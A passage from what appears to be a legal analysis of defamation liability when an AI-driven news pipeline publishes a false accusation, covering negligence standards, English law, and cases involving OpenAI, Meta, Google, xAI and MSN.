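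The pipeline's own records could be decisive evidence. Acutus, for example, published articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. If a reviewer's note on the treasurer's story read "source does not support theft", the operator could hardly claim it had no warning. The law is unsettled on whether a warning that no person opened counts as the operator's own doubt. This matters a great deal for the mayor's case but less for the treasurer's, because leaving such warnings unread is itself good evidence of negligence.

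Comparing costs can also help decide whether publishing without review is negligent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that reviewing an article costs $10, that a reviewer catches 30% of false accusations, and that each false accusation does $50,000 of harm. Review is then worth its cost if more than one article in 1,500 contains a false accusation, since 0.3 × $50,000 / 1,500 = $10. Few sites would reach that rate across all their articles, but one that covered criminal charges might, and its operator would struggle to justify publishing crime stories without review.

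Under English defamation law, a claimant must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm, but does not have to prove negligence. The publisher must then establish a defence, such as truth or a reasonable belief that publishing the statement was in the public interest. Not reading the article helps the defendant in the mayor's American case, but it is likely to hurt a defendant in England, because an operator who did not know what the statement was will have trouble showing any belief about it.

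A court in Kiel, Germany, decided one of the closest real cases in February 2024. Software on a business-information website had automatically attached an official notice to the wrong company, so the site reported that a solvent firm faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator argued that no person had been involved, but the court held it directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software and publish the results. The case concerned register data, not articles by a language model, but the same reasoning would also apply to the treasurer's story.

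### The model's developer and the platform

The treasurer might prefer to sue the company that made the model, which has more money, but the main American decision, *Walters v. OpenAI*, counts against her. In that case, ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The judge also found no negligence and rejected the argument that OpenAI was at fault simply for releasing a system it knew could make errors.

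Given that last point, arguing that publishing unread content is always careless may not be enough, because a court may require proof of a particular failure. But a news site is in a weaker position than OpenAI was, because it presents its articles as fact and its readers do not usually set out to test them. A label disclosing the use of AI would not change this much, since a reader can know that software wrote a report and still believe it.

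Other cases have left the law unclear. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, including that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and they settled in August 2025. He then sued Google over its AI's statements about him. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google, over a false statement in its AI search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the firm. Both Google cases were still pending at the start of 2026. In Germany, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025, after Grok posted a false claim on X that the campaign group Campact received public money. Grok posts from its own public account, so xAI was the publisher as well as the developer.

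In the treasurer's case those roles are separate, since the developer returned a draft to one customer, the site, which put it online. OpenAI's terms of use require customers to evaluate output for accuracy before sharing it, with human review where appropriate. A contract between OpenAI and the site cannot take away the treasurer's rights, but it supports the view that checking was the site's job. Her claim against the developer would be stronger if she could show that the developer knew of a specific recurring fault and ignored it.

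European product law will not help her much either. A new directive that applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a damaged reputation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

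The platform's legal position depends on whether it carried the article or wrote something itself. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a social network from most claims over what others post, even after a complaint. The site could not easily claim that protection for its pipeline, because the law excludes anyone even partly responsible for creating the content. The site's operator chose the sources and wrote the instructions. A platform that generates its own summary, as Google does in search, has the same difficulty.

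In the EU, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. The treasurer should therefore send the platform a precise complaint with the court record attached. This also helps with the operator, who can no longer claim that no person knew about the content once somebody has read her letter.

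A platform that promotes an article can be sued along with the site that published it. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning found his photograph on an article about another broadcaster's trial over alleged sexual misconduct. BNN Breaking, a site that used AI to rewrite other outlets' news, had published the article, and Microsoft's MSN portal had promoted it to readers in Ireland. Fanning sued both companies, and the case was still pending in mid-2024. BNN Breaking has since shut down. A claimant may need a second defendant because a site that costs a few dollars a day to run can disappear long before a court reaches judgment.
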